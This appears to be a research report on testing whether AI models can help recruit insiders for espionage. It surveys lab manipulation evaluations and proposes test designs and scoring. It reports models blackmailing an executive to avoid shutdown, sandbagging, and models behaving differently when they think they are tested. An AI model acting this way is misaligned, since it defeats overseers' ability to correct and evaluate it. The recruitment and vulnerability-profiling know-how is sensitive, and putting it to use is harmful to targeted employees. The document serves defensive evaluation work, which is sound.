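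Google's way of measuring manipulation is stronger than its definition. A company representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that its new tests included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design with three phases:

1. Researchers recruit participants and record their opinions.
2. They randomly assign each person to a comparison group with no AI, to a model with a hidden goal, or to a model that also has explicit instructions to manipulate.
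3. They record the person's opinion again, offer a chance to act on it, ask about the experience and explain what the study was really about.

The first two phases allow a fair comparison, and giving participants a chance to act shows what they do as well as what they say. Like Akbulut and colleagues, the design also measures how well manipulation works separately from how often the model attempts it. A recruitment test could borrow most of this design, but it would need participants with something to protect, because Google's volunteers have no employer to betray.

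Elsewhere, the framework discusses insiders as a danger to Google's own models. For models that reach the manipulation level, Google recommends security measures that may include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks on staff with sensitive access. Google therefore plans for the risk that employees will steal a model, but the framework includes no test of whether a model could help someone recruit those employees.

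### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

Of the three frameworks, only Anthropic's mentions building relationships. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the framework's two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires running a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. The model must also show "autonomous relationship building and trust exploitation" and be able to change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

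Those last abilities are close to the ones a case officer uses to develop a source, but in the test the model has to run a social media campaign lasting several weeks. It works on simulated platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. The simulation bans accounts and limits how often the model can post, which tests whether it adapts. In one scenario the model tries to reduce turnout for a political candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between demographic groups.

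Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score at the hardest level. It uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

| Helpful-only model | Reducing turnout (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
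| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability, and because Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence. Only tests with real people can show whether someone comes to trust a model or still holds a changed belief later. The fully trained models refused both tasks.

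Anthropic is right about the second problem, since simulated voters could be too cooperative, as Chen's simulated customers were. But it is uncomfortable to call the result "inconclusive" when the model scored close to the maximum. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test, and it has continued to release models in the meantime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, places that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same test. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on influence campaigns, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

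For recruitment, the larger problem is that the test rewards breadth. A campaign can succeed by slightly influencing thousands of strangers, but a recruiter has to influence one person a great deal. A model could score 32 out of 32 without learning anything private about anyone.

### Tests of refusal

System cards also report how often models refuse harmful tasks that include surveillance, which is the closest they come to covering the spotting and assessing stages. Anthropic gave its models control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks in three areas, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7 per cent of the tasks. Opus 5 refused 93.8 per cent. The card doesn't break the rates down by area, so the refusal rate for surveillance alone could be higher or lower.

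Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. A recruiter could exploit this by claiming to be investigating staff for a company's security department.

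Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was quicker than earlier models to raise concerns about the purpose of a request, for instance by asking about it before starting work. This may stop a careless user, but case officers lie about their purpose as part of their job. A model could also pass every refusal test and still help someone recruit insiders if their questions look like a headhunter's.

### The EU Code of Practice

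European regulation gives developers a reason to keep testing manipulation. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires providers to assess four risks in every case: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

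The Code is voluntary, as the chairs who led the chapter's drafting explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The Code still seems to have had some effect. Anthropic's two manipulation tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet the Code and a similar Californian law, rather than from its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy.

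Whether the Code covers insider recruitment depends on whom the recruiter approaches. Its definition of harmful manipulation concerns attempts to influence "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and it mentions deception, personalised targeting and conversations over several turns. A deputy minister or the head of a power company would count as a high-stakes decision-maker. The customer support staff whom criminals bribed at Coinbase probably wouldn't, despite the damage that followed. The Code also largely leaves test design to developers, so a provider can assess manipulation thoroughly without testing for recruitment.

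### Government institutes

Government testers have also concentrated on persuasion. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of nearly 20,000 conversations about policy. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that leading models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models also got people to give more of their own money to charity.

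This study's human opponents make it more useful than most for judging recruitment, since earlier trials often compared models with ordinary members of the public. It suggests that a lack of conversational skill is unlikely to be a model's main limitation. But giving to charity is legal and admirable, so the result may not apply to recruiting insiders. Tadepalli also argues that there is no sign of such persuasive power in the real world, even though it is available to every campaign and intelligence agency.

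### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), which tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. Each model handled company email and learned from it that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers recorded how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

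| Model | Runs in which it used blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

The researchers adapted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because these models often misunderstood the original, so the rates for these two models aren't strictly comparable with the others.

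Blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's plans, but either alone could cause it. Direct instructions not to use employees' personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever led the model to each conclusion may also have affected its behaviour.

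Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario was contrived. The inbox was short, the affair and the shutdown were described close together, and the deadline left little time for anything else. A model trained on many stories might have recognised the scenario as fiction and continued it in the expected way. The researchers say that they deliberately closed off gentler options, and that placing so many important facts side by side may have made blackmail unusually prominent. They also knew of no case of a deployed model behaving this way.

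They reply that the models often recognised in their written reasoning that blackmail was wrong and went ahead anyway, so safety training had not reliably prevented it. They also point out that companies are giving models more access to email and more freedom to act, and that with enough use some models will encounter strange situations. The experiment is good evidence that these models could choose blackmail without anyone asking them to, but its percentages are almost useless for estimating how often that would happen in an ordinary office.

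Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had used blackmail in this evaluation. That is an improvement, but the scenario was famous by then, and the training data for newer models may have included descriptions of it.

They are also better at noticing tests. In a separate set of behavioural audits, Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they regarded the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice they made. It found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). According to the post, Anthropic doesn't say how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a blackmail rate of zero could partly reflect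 models behaving well because they think they are being tested.

For insider recruitment, the experiment is useful mainly as a test of propensity. The model chose to put pressure on someone with authority inside an organisation, which a misaligned system might do to gain help. The experiment hardly tested the model's ability to find a personal vulnerability, since any model that could read the emails would come across the affair. The researchers also did not measure whether the threat would work. They counted the blackmail message as the result, and no executive had to decide how to respond.

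### Which stages have no test

Set against the recruitment cycle, the public tests from developers and government institutes cover the middle thinly and the end not at all.

| Stage | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Refusal of surveillance tasks | How well a model picks out people with useful access |
| Assessing | The blackmail experiment | Hidden or ambiguous vulnerabilities, and false leads |
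| Developing | Anthropic's influence campaigns | Trust between the model and one real person over weeks |
| Recruiting | Google's manipulation studies, the UK institute's donations, MakeMePay | A request that could cost someone their job or freedom |
| Handling | None | Everything |
| Handing over or ending contact | None | Everything |

Academic researchers have gone further on the first three stages, with studies of account linking, profiling and week-long text conversations. Developers could repeat any of these studies with each new model, but none of the frameworks requires them to, so the academic results go out of date quickly.

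Some relevant tests may be unpublished. Intelligence services have good reason to try models as recruiters and keep the results secret, and developers can withhold results that would help an attacker. But the published system cards give a company no estimate of the risk to its own staff.

No developer has published a test that links the stages by having a model search a person's records for a vulnerability and then measuring whether what it found made the approach more successful. In the persuasion studies, the model receives little or no information about a person's troubles. In the blackmail experiment, it receives a ready-made secret, and nobody responds to its threat.

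## How could recruitment capability be tested directly without harming anyone?

Researchers can test most of the recruitment process on fictional people. A model can look for a weakness in a fictional employee's file, then try to exploit it in conversation with a simulated employee. Testing whether real people will agree to make a sacrifice requires volunteers and a harmless request. Researchers have run parts of such a test, but nobody appears to have published one that covers the whole process, from finding a weakness in a file to getting a person to agree.

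| Design | What the model has to do | What researchers have already run |
|---|---|---|
| Case files that stop before the crime | Judge who was at risk | Nothing on espionage, but similar tests on forecasting and share trading |
| Fictional files with planted vulnerabilities | Find the weakness, and notice when there isn't one | Close versions that look for guilty insiders rather than potential recruits |
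| Simulated targets | Persuade a model or an actor playing an employee | Simulated scams and attempts to extract information |
| Consenting volunteers | Get a real person to grant a harmless request | Trials with donations, investments and a phone app |

### Case files that stop before the crime

In one proposed test, the tester would take a convicted spy's file, remove everything dated after the spying began, and mix it with files on colleagues who never spied. The model would then judge who was at risk. Later accounts of a spy's life are full of hindsight, so the files would have to be records made at the time, such as appraisals and credit reports.

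Contamination is a bigger problem. Training data includes accounts of famous spies, so a model given Aldrich Ames's file could repeat what he did instead of working out from the file what he might do. Forecasting researchers have the same problem when they ask models to "predict" past events, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it makes the results hard to trust.

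Removing the names from past spy cases may not stop a model from recognising them. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) describes a test in which models read 400 summaries of company news with the names removed, and picked the company from four similar ones. A guess based only on how much news each company generated would have been right 28 per cent of the time. The paper concludes from the models' answers that masking "hides names, not companies". A spy's career is probably at least as distinctive as a company's news. Masking worked better in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), where the input contained only numbers. Given only a share's name, a model traded on what it remembered and lost money, but it made no trades when a code replaced the name. However, reducing a personal file to numbers would remove most of what a case officer wants to know.

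Telling the model to ignore later events is also unreliable. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites research in which such instructions only partly suppressed what models knew. A more useful check is to ask the model for the outcome without showing it the evidence, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does with share prices. If a model given only a job title and a year can say that the person became a spy, the tester should discard that file.

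Even a vague memory can inflate a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

Forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the fraction of the distance to the truth that memory moves the forecast. Suppose a model with no memory of the case would give someone a 30 per cent chance of having become a spy, and the person did. Its squared error is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth (w = 0.5), to 65 per cent, the error falls to (0.65 − 1)² ≈ 0.12, so the model gets three-quarters of the benefit of perfect recall.

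The standard check for contamination compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did better on the older questions, because models have legitimately learned more about events close to the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with another that can't have seen the answers, or looking for a sudden change in accuracy at the cut-off date, though there are too few spies to use the second method here.

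The remaining options are obscure, altered or newly released cases. According to Zhang and Stadie's analysis, a model's memory helps it little with obscure cases, but the files on these cases are often thin. If a tester changes a spy's debts and marriage to disguise him, nobody knows whether the altered man would have spied. Newly released court files and clearance decisions are the cleanest source, although clearance decisions record only a judgement of risk, and each new model's training data may include the files used to test the last one. The design also tests whether a model can identify who spied, whereas a recruiter wants to know who would accept an approach. More than half of known American spies volunteered, so a model could do well on the test by recognising volunteers.

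### Fictional files with planted vulnerabilities

Testers can invent employees and decide in advance which ones have a vulnerability and what it is. Each employee's file might contain emails, posts, appraisals and financial records. Some files would include a planted vulnerability, such as a gambling debt that the model can find only by comparing two documents, and the rest would have none.

A test could use 40 invented files, 20 with a planted vulnerability and 20 without. A model and a panel of experts would both read all 40.

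| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities found | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Clean files in which they "found" one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Recall (share of planted vulnerabilities found) | 90% | 70% |
| Precision (share of findings that were real) | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% | 14 ÷ 16 = 87.5% |

The model would appear to beat the experts by 20 percentage points if the test had no clean files, but it looks much less discerning when they are included. A program that reported a vulnerability in every file would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent, so the model's precision of 60 per cent is only a little better than using no judgement at all.

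The gap widens when vulnerabilities are rarer. Suppose the error rates stay the same and 50 people in a workforce of 1,000 have the vulnerability. The model would find 45 of them and wrongly flag 570 others, so only about 7 per cent of the people it flagged would have the vulnerability (45 ÷ 615). The experts would find 35 and wrongly flag 95, so about 27 per cent of the people they flagged would have it (35 ÷ 130).

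A criminal sending thousands of messages might still prefer the model because it misses fewer people. An intelligence service that fears being reported would probably prefer the experts. A test should therefore publish the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately.

Forty files are also too few to settle whether the model or the experts are better at finding vulnerabilities. The model found 18 of 20, so its true recall could plausibly be from 70 to 97 per cent, while the experts' could be from 48 to 85 per cent. The difference in false alarm rates is clearer, with plausible ranges of 39 to 78 per cent for the model and 3 to 30 per cent for the experts.

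In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) hid four signs of an insider attack among 381 ordinary computer log entries. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o found all four every time, but Claude also flagged 35 to 42 of the ordinary entries, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. On a control set of 385 entries with no signs of an attack, they flagged 45 and 177 respectively. These are old models, and log entries are much simpler than people, but a test without ordinary entries would have given both models a perfect score.

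*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), the closest precedent, is a benchmark for defenders. It simulated 51 days at a fictional company with one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious insider. Ten models read the company's records, about 96 per cent of which were harmless, while the answer key was kept in a separate file. Eight models got the same final score for identifying the disgruntled and malicious insiders. But on records from before anyone had done anything wrong, most of these eight flagged only about 2 per cent of innocent staff, while one flagged 81 per cent (39 of 48 people). With so few insiders, the ranking of models is uncertain, but the difference in false alarms is large enough to take seriously.

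Flynt's benchmark also shows the value of a good decoy. The malicious insider hijacked a colleague's account, and all ten models detected the hijacking, but eight still treated the colleague as a suspect. Clean files in a recruitment test should contain similar decoys, such as a large debt that the person has repaid or an angry post about a football club. Otherwise a model can succeed by treating any sign of trouble as a vulnerability.

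The tester should also allow only one or two answers per file and require evidence for each. A model that lists ten weaknesses for everyone will eventually include the planted one. An answer of "money" shouldn't count if the planted vulnerability is a grudge over a lost promotion.

The fictional files have to be consistent, and hard enough to test the model. If a language model writes them without supervision, it may have someone divorce in March in one document and in June in another. Flynt avoided this by having ordinary software track the facts while language models only worded the documents. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of synthetic people for privacy tests, could be a starting point for some characters.

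The difficulty of fictional files is harder to control. *Chimera* (2025) used AI agents to simulate innocent and malicious employees at three organisations. The same detection methods had an average F1 score of 0.83 on its data and 0.99 on an older synthetic dataset, so the difference came from the data. A model's score on fictional files means little until people have read the same files and shown how hard they are.

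Text written by models may be especially easy for models to read. Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, had models score employees' reviews of their employers for signs of insider risk, from 0 to 1. The models' scores differed from the intended scores by 0.09 on average for invented reviews, and from an expert's scores by about 0.25 for real ones. Some of that gap may come from the expert's judgement, but the invented reviews were also more repetitive. People should write at least some of the fictional files, so that the tester can check whether the model does worse on those than on files written by models.

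### Conversations with simulated targets

A good profile might still be useless in conversation. Simulations like those by Kumarage's and Yuan's teams cost less than experiments on people and can cover more situations, as *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) explains. A recruitment test would need a simulated target who has something to lose and can report the recruitment attempt.

The score should depend on what the target does, since a polite reply can look like progress. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), which tests AI agents as victims of scams, records each agent's actions in a simulated environment and measures how much money the agent loses, how soon it recognises the attack and whether the attack succeeds. A recruitment test could instead make the tested model the attacker and record whether a simulated employee hands over a fictional document or contacts the security team.

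Testers could also use simulated targets to check whether finding a person's vulnerabilities helps a model recruit them, though this test is only a proposal. They would give each simulated employee a hidden sheet describing the employee's wants, loyalties and limits. The model would then approach some employees using their own file, some using a colleague's file and some with no file. Suppose it succeeded with 30, 25 and 10 per cent of them respectively. Of the 20 percentage points gained by using an employee's own file instead of no file, 15 would come from having any plausible personal detail and only 5 from having the right person's file.

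The result would be partly circular, because a simulated employee whose sheet lists money as a motive will respond to money. It would show whether the model can find and use the right motive, but not whether that motive moves real people. A tester could check some of the conversations by having actors play the same employees. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes a project that compared 3,200 simulated phone-scam conversations with 179 hours of people deliberately keeping scammers talking.

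A simulated target can also change the recruiter's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. They think this happened because the two groups behaved differently. Counting threats or appeals to guilt in simulated conversations could therefore overstate how often a model would use them on real people, even if the simulated targets' final decisions were realistic.

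### Volunteers and a harmless request

Only trials with people can show whether a model persuades people. In Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies, the model argued for or against a public policy, or promoted an invented investment fund or food supplement. Afterward, participants believed they could commit part of a real bonus to their choice. In the American policy study, for example, they could choose to donate some of a $3 bonus to an invented charity that shared their view. The control group read biased information cards instead of talking to a model, so the comparison measured how much conversation added to the effect of one-sided information.

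The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and its results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A recruitment trial on American students would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model could recruit, for example, customer support staff in India.

Gressel's seven-day trial comes closer to the slow work of developing a source, but the model did not start with a profile of each volunteer's hopes and troubles. Casoria and Romano had profiles that covered hopes but not troubles, and they never contacted anyone. As a next step, they propose live conversations, overseen by an ethics board, to compare tailored approaches with ordinary ones.

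A trial could combine these methods by having volunteers role-play a week of work for a fictional company, with a bonus for keeping a set of codes confidential. They would know that outsiders might approach them, but not who the outsiders were or what they wanted. Some approaches would come from a model that had read the volunteer's own profile, some from a model that had read another volunteer's profile, and some from a trained person. Volunteers who shared a code would lose part of the bonus, a far smaller loss than they would risk by betraying a real employer. Nobody appears to have run this trial.

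### Who should score the answers

The test's writers know which vulnerability they planted in a fictional file, but its usefulness is a matter of judgement. Former case officers can judge whether a recruiter could act on it, and clearance adjudicators can judge whether the file supports it and whether the person has already dealt with the problem. Both groups should read answers from people and models in random order, without knowing which is which. Before the test, they should also check the files that are meant to contain no vulnerability, because a writer can include one by accident.

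The scoring needs more than one expert. In Gelman and Hastings' study, a single researcher scored 385 real reviews. Checking the largest disagreements with the models revealed several mistakes, including two reviews scored as zero because a section was blank. Other disagreements were about interpretation. The expert rated a software developer who wrote that "there's no amount of money that is 'enough' to me" as a critical risk, while both models' scores indicated little risk. The developer wanted a more challenging job, so a recruiter offering cash might have failed, and a second expert might have agreed with the models.

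Raters can agree often by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85 per cent of files. If each calls half of the files vulnerable, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, and kappa is 0.70. If each calls only 10 per cent vulnerable, chance would produce 82 per cent agreement, and kappa falls to about 0.17. When most files are clean, high overall agreement can therefore hide serious disagreement about which files are vulnerable.

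A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right, either. Thirteen experts agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.92, using a version of kappa for several raters) when Casoria and Romano asked them which phase of intelligence work various skills belonged to. That is a much easier question than whether a stranger would betray an employer. Case officers from one service may also share the same training and make the same mistakes.

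Models can score thousands of answers cheaply, but they may favour long, fluent answers or answers that resemble their own. Akbulut and colleagues checked their model judge against 5,401 human annotations of 499 responses. They used it only on the public policy conversations because they had not validated it for finance or health. A recruitment test should check its judge separately on answers written by people and by models. If the judge agrees with experts about the models' answers but scores people's answers lower than the experts do, the test will overstate how well models perform relative to people.

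Rigid scoring can underestimate a model's ability. Flynt gave models no credit for correctly identifying a behaviour unless they used its exact label. This prevents disputes over which answers count, but the scores then reflect how well a model follows the required format as well as its insight.

### Baselines and an uplift trial

A model's score should be compared with several baselines. The simplest is a program that gives the same answer for every employee, such as "wants more money and feels undervalued". Another is a prediction based only on the person's job and age. A model that can't beat these baselines has extracted little useful information from the employee's file.

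The human comparison group should include both novices and former case officers, with the same time limit and ordinary search tools. Fictional people don't appear on the web, so the tester has to build a small searchable collection of invented pages about them. If the model gets all the documents in one folder while people have to search for each one, the comparison will favour the model.

An uplift trial would randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and would test the model alone on the same files. The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For a yes-or-no result, a common rule of thumb is:

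People per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average success rate and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. For a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, so each group needs about 96 people. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent takes about 300 per group. Few researchers could find that many former case officers. Each officer could assess several files, but one officer's results tend to be similar, so ten files from one officer provide less information than one file from each of ten officers.

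The trial should also record time, because a success rate doesn't measure speed. If people with the model find no more vulnerabilities than people without it but finish in a tenth of the time, a recruiter using the model could search ten times as many files.

### Refusals and awareness of being tested

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. Suppose a model refuses to read half of the 20 planted files and finds the vulnerability in 9 of the other 10. Its recall is 45 per cent if refusals count as failures and 90 per cent if they are excluded. A careless user would get the lower figure, while a determined user might get something closer to the higher one. The model's true ability could be below 90 per cent if it refused the harder files.

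Refusals also distort the scores on clean files. A model that refuses everything raises no false alarms, so if refusals aren't scored separately, all 20 clean files would be marked correct. Testers should therefore report the refusal rate, along with results for attempted files and for all files. Where possible, the developer should also test a version of the model with less safety training, as Anthropic does in its influence-campaign test.

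Safeguards that seem firm can disappear with a small change to the set-up. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from three developers to maintain a human persona, then asked them, 100 times each, whether they were an AI or pressed them to admit it. None of them ever admitted it, so their usual honesty about being an AI did not show how well they could impersonate someone.

Models can also recognise tests, and a fictional employee with one convenient secret and no routine emails would make a test obvious. A model that wants to hide an ability might then fail on purpose, known as sandbagging, which *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes as a threat to capability tests. Recognition can also distort tests of propensity. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that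 a simulation has no real consequences.

The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It also cites a finding that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. But a model may notice a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes studies in which researchers directly altered models' awareness of testing, and the effects differed in size and direction from model to model.

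To check whether refusal or caution is hiding some of a model's ability, a tester can truthfully tell some copies of the model that the people are fictional and the task is a test, and give other copies no explanation. If the informed copies find many more vulnerabilities, refusal or caution was lowering the others' scores. Equal scores would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the uninformed copies might have recognised the test anyway. Comparing results on fictional files with results on the real files of consenting volunteers would help show whether the fiction itself affects the scores.

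### Consent, deception and privacy

Testers should use fictional people by default, because then nobody can be exposed, frightened or blackmailed. They should involve real people only when the question depends on how people behave, and should then use the fewest and mildest interventions that can answer it.

Volunteers can't behave naturally if they know which message is the test, so trials of persuasion usually involve some deception. The ethics board for Gressel and colleagues' study approved it because the risk was no greater than that of ordinary online messaging, telling participants in advance would have ruined the experiment, no honest alternative would work, and participants would learn the truth immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, monitored messages for warning signs, read the conversations twice a day and had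 rules for stopping. They recorded no harm, but one participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", so the deception was at least somewhat upsetting.

A fair consent form would tell volunteers that the study involves deception and that someone may try to get them to break a rule. Volunteers who are told only that the study is about online friendship haven't clearly agreed to an attempted recruitment. The warning would probably lower the success rate, but it might also make the trial more realistic, because many employees with access to secrets receive similar warnings. An employer shouldn't run such a trial on its own staff without independent oversight, because people find it hard to refuse their boss and may fear losing their jobs if they fail the test.

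Debriefing has to undo the false beliefs the study created. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a video and a written explanation, then made them pass a quiz. In a recruitment trial, researchers should also tell participants who gave in that many others did too, and should never tell employers which participants gave in.

Profiling volunteers raises separate legal questions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even if the person has made it public, and has stricter rules for information about health, religion, politics and sex life. Casoria and Romano obtained written consent, replaced names with codes, encrypted the profiles and planned to keep the raw data for 12 months. Participants could withdraw without penalty. But a volunteer can't consent for a sister or colleague who appears in their posts, so researchers should remove other people's details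 before giving the posts to the model.

Using stolen records is much harder to justify. One volunteer's permission doesn't cover the thousands of other people in a leaked database, and in some countries merely possessing it may be illegal. Sending sensitive text to a model's developer can also be a problem. Gressel and colleagues could not ethically send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they tested safety filters on invented ones. A tester who wants to know how models handle breached data can similarly use a fictional database with realistic fields, spelling mistakes and outdated addresses.

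### What to publish

Testers should publish the scores, the methods and a few sample files, but withhold the other files and all conversations in which the model succeeded. Companies and regulators could use the scores to compare models and see whether the risk is growing, and other researchers could find mistakes in the methods, such as a test without clean files. Publishing all the files would let future models train on the answers, and a recruiter could use a successful conversation as a script.

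Some researchers have been more open. Flynt released the entire *OrgForge-IT* dataset and software. These help defenders look for insiders, so there is less reason to hide them, though they too may end up in training data. Akbulut and colleagues published their testing materials, which concern public policy, savings and sleep rather than access to secrets, and they aim to release their data.

There is also a case for publishing less. Criminals could use a ranking of models by recruitment ability to choose one, and a detailed scoring method could help someone train a better recruiter by rewarding high scores. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) addresses a similar problem with AI companies' defences against their own insiders, and proposes sending most of the evidence to regulators in confidence.

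If the developer writes the files, runs the test and keeps everything but the score secret, nobody outside can tell whether the files were too easy or whether the clean ones really were clean. An independent institute could hold the files, run the test on every developer's models and let approved researchers inspect the test. It could also replace the files regularly and publish the old ones once they no longer matter, after removing anything that would help a recruiter.

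Publishing the ranking is the hardest part to defend. A serious intelligence service can run its own comparison, so withholding the scores would mainly keep them from less capable criminals and the companies those criminals target. If a model did far better than experts, the tester should tell the model's developer and the authorities before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw.

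## What would a test score say about real risk, and what could defenders do with it?

A model could score very well on such a test and still recruit few people, because after the first message people have to reply, keep talking and agree to a harmful request. AI's effect on that last step has the least evidence. Estimating how many people would complete each step gives a rough idea of the danger and of which defences might reduce it.

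### From approaches to recruits

The number of recruits that a campaign can expect is the product of four quantities:

Expected recruits = approaches × share who reply × share of those who stay in contact × share of those who agree

Take 1,000 approaches. If 10 per cent of people reply, 20 per cent of them stay in contact, and 1 per cent of those agree to misuse their access:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2

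The recruiter would need about five such campaigns for each recruit. A model that doubled the replies would raise the expected number of recruits per campaign from 0.2 to 0.4. But if 5 per cent of the people approached report the contact, each campaign also produces 50 warnings, and one may be enough to start an investigation. These rates are invented, because nobody appears to have published real ones for a whole campaign.

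| Stage | Invented figure | What a model might change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 1,000 | Make each one cheaper | Profiles cost from about 15 cents to $4 |
| Replies | 10% | Make messages more relevant | Personalised emails got 1.5 to 2 times as many clicks in the German trial |
| Staying in contact | 20% | Keep up an attentive conversation | 22 volunteers trusted a model more than human partners over a week |
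| Agreement | 1% | Match the offer to the person | No trial in which agreeing could cost someone their job or freedom |

Cheap profiling matters little if few people are willing to be recruited. In this example, making the profiles free wouldn't add any recruits. If only two of the 1,000 people would accept an offer from anyone, even perfect profiles and messages could produce at most two recruits.

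A profile would be more useful if it helped the recruiter choose which 1,000 people to contact. If a model could pick people who were ten times as likely to agree, the same campaign would produce two recruits instead of 0.2. But there is little evidence that models can judge who is willing.

Improvements at separate stages may not multiply, either. A more appealing first message could attract more replies from people who are merely curious and likely to drop out later. A test should therefore follow the same people from the first message to the final request.

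Recruiters don't need AI to get replies from people with access to secrets. Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consulting company in 2018 and advertised jobs. According to the Justice Department, 90 per cent of the résumés he received came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. A model could hardly have done better at finding people with access, but someone who sends a résumé may not be willing to hand over secrets.

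Willingness can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that federal layoffs have pushed thousands of government employees and contractors into an uncertain job market, which gives foreign intelligence services new opportunities. Layoffs could therefore make a model more dangerous without changing its test score.

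### Does low cost help weak recruiters?

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argue that the work of persuading people who reply limits scammers more than the number of replies does. A language model can do that work, so one scammer with a laptop could run thousands of conversations at once. They add that only states could once carry out targeted attacks on individuals, and that models combined with data brokers' files let others do so.

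Whether this applies to recruitment depends on what a failed approach costs. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a formula for the share of people who must be worth attacking before it pays to attack everyone:

Break-even share = C ÷ (G + C)

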